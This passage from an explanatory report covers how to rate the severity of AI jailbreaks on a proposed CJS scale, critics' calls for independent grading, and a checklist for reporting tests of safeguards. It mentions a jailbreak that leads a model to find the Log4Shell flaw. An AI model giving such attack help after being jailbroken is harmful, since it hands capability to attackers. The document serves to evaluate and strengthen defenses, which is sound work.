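The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers can raise this level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0.

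Capability gain depends on the other tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A defense can therefore lose its value without becoming weaker, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

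Testers could use the scale to weight failures, but they should not average the levels, because each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as bad as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks, so a defense that prevented one CJS-4 jailbreak but allowed 50 CJS-1 jailbreaks would be a clear improvement.

The scale could also show when a fix isn't worth much. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. If weaker models offered the same help, the classifier probably prevented little harm. But it was part of Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, and losing access to the whole model had hurt users badly.

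Critics mostly accept the need for a scale but doubt that developers should apply it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies have a reason to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They support Anthropic's draft but want public scoring rules and, eventually, an independent organization to do the grading. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, recommends that the government set up its own process for assessing new jailbreaks and deciding how to respond.

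Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Many organizations used CVSS scores alone to decide what to fix first, although the scores didn't account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or what the affected system could do. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot carries a very different risk from the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. The newsletter suggests moving the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit, though its author helped found OWASP's own scoring project.

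### What a report on a defense should state

Readers can check a developer's decision only if the report includes the numbers behind it, and many reports leave them out. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were related.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a reporting standard that initially covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results separately for each version of a product, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The list below combines these proposals with the methods described in earlier sections.

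| Topic | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm, the attackers, and their access, knowledge and resources |
| System | The model, the defense, the dates, and each product version the results cover |
| Criteria fixed in advance | What counts as a failure, the smallest benefit that matters, the largest acceptable rise in false refusals, the attack budget, and when testing stops |
| Baseline | The comparison system and every way it differs from the defended one |
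| Test inputs | Their sources, the attack families, and which ones the developers had already seen |
| Attackers | Their skill and tools, what they knew about the defense, and the effort of those who failed as well as those who succeeded |
| Results | Failures and independent trials for both systems, with confidence intervals that allow for related prompts |
| Judge | Its error rates on each system and how people checked its verdicts |
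| Positive control | How often the same attacks succeeded against a system known to be weak |
| Remaining ability | How useful the model's answers are after a successful attack |
| Costs | False refusals overall and for the groups most affected, plus computing costs |
| Decision | The break-even value, the ranges for guessed inputs, and who supplied the guesses |
| Retesting | The date or event that will lead to a new test |

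Kaur recommends registering the criteria publicly before the developer decides on a release, so that nobody can quietly change them to suit the results. The criteria should include at least one result that would lead the developer to change or remove the defense. For example, a developer could commit to keeping a new filter only if attacks succeed at most half as often as with the old filter at the same false-refusal rate, and the new filter blocks no more than 0.5% of harmless queries.

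If developers need to keep some details private so that attackers can't use them, they can give the full criteria to an outside reviewer before the test and publish a redacted version. If they later find a good reason to change a criterion, they should report the result under both the old and new versions.
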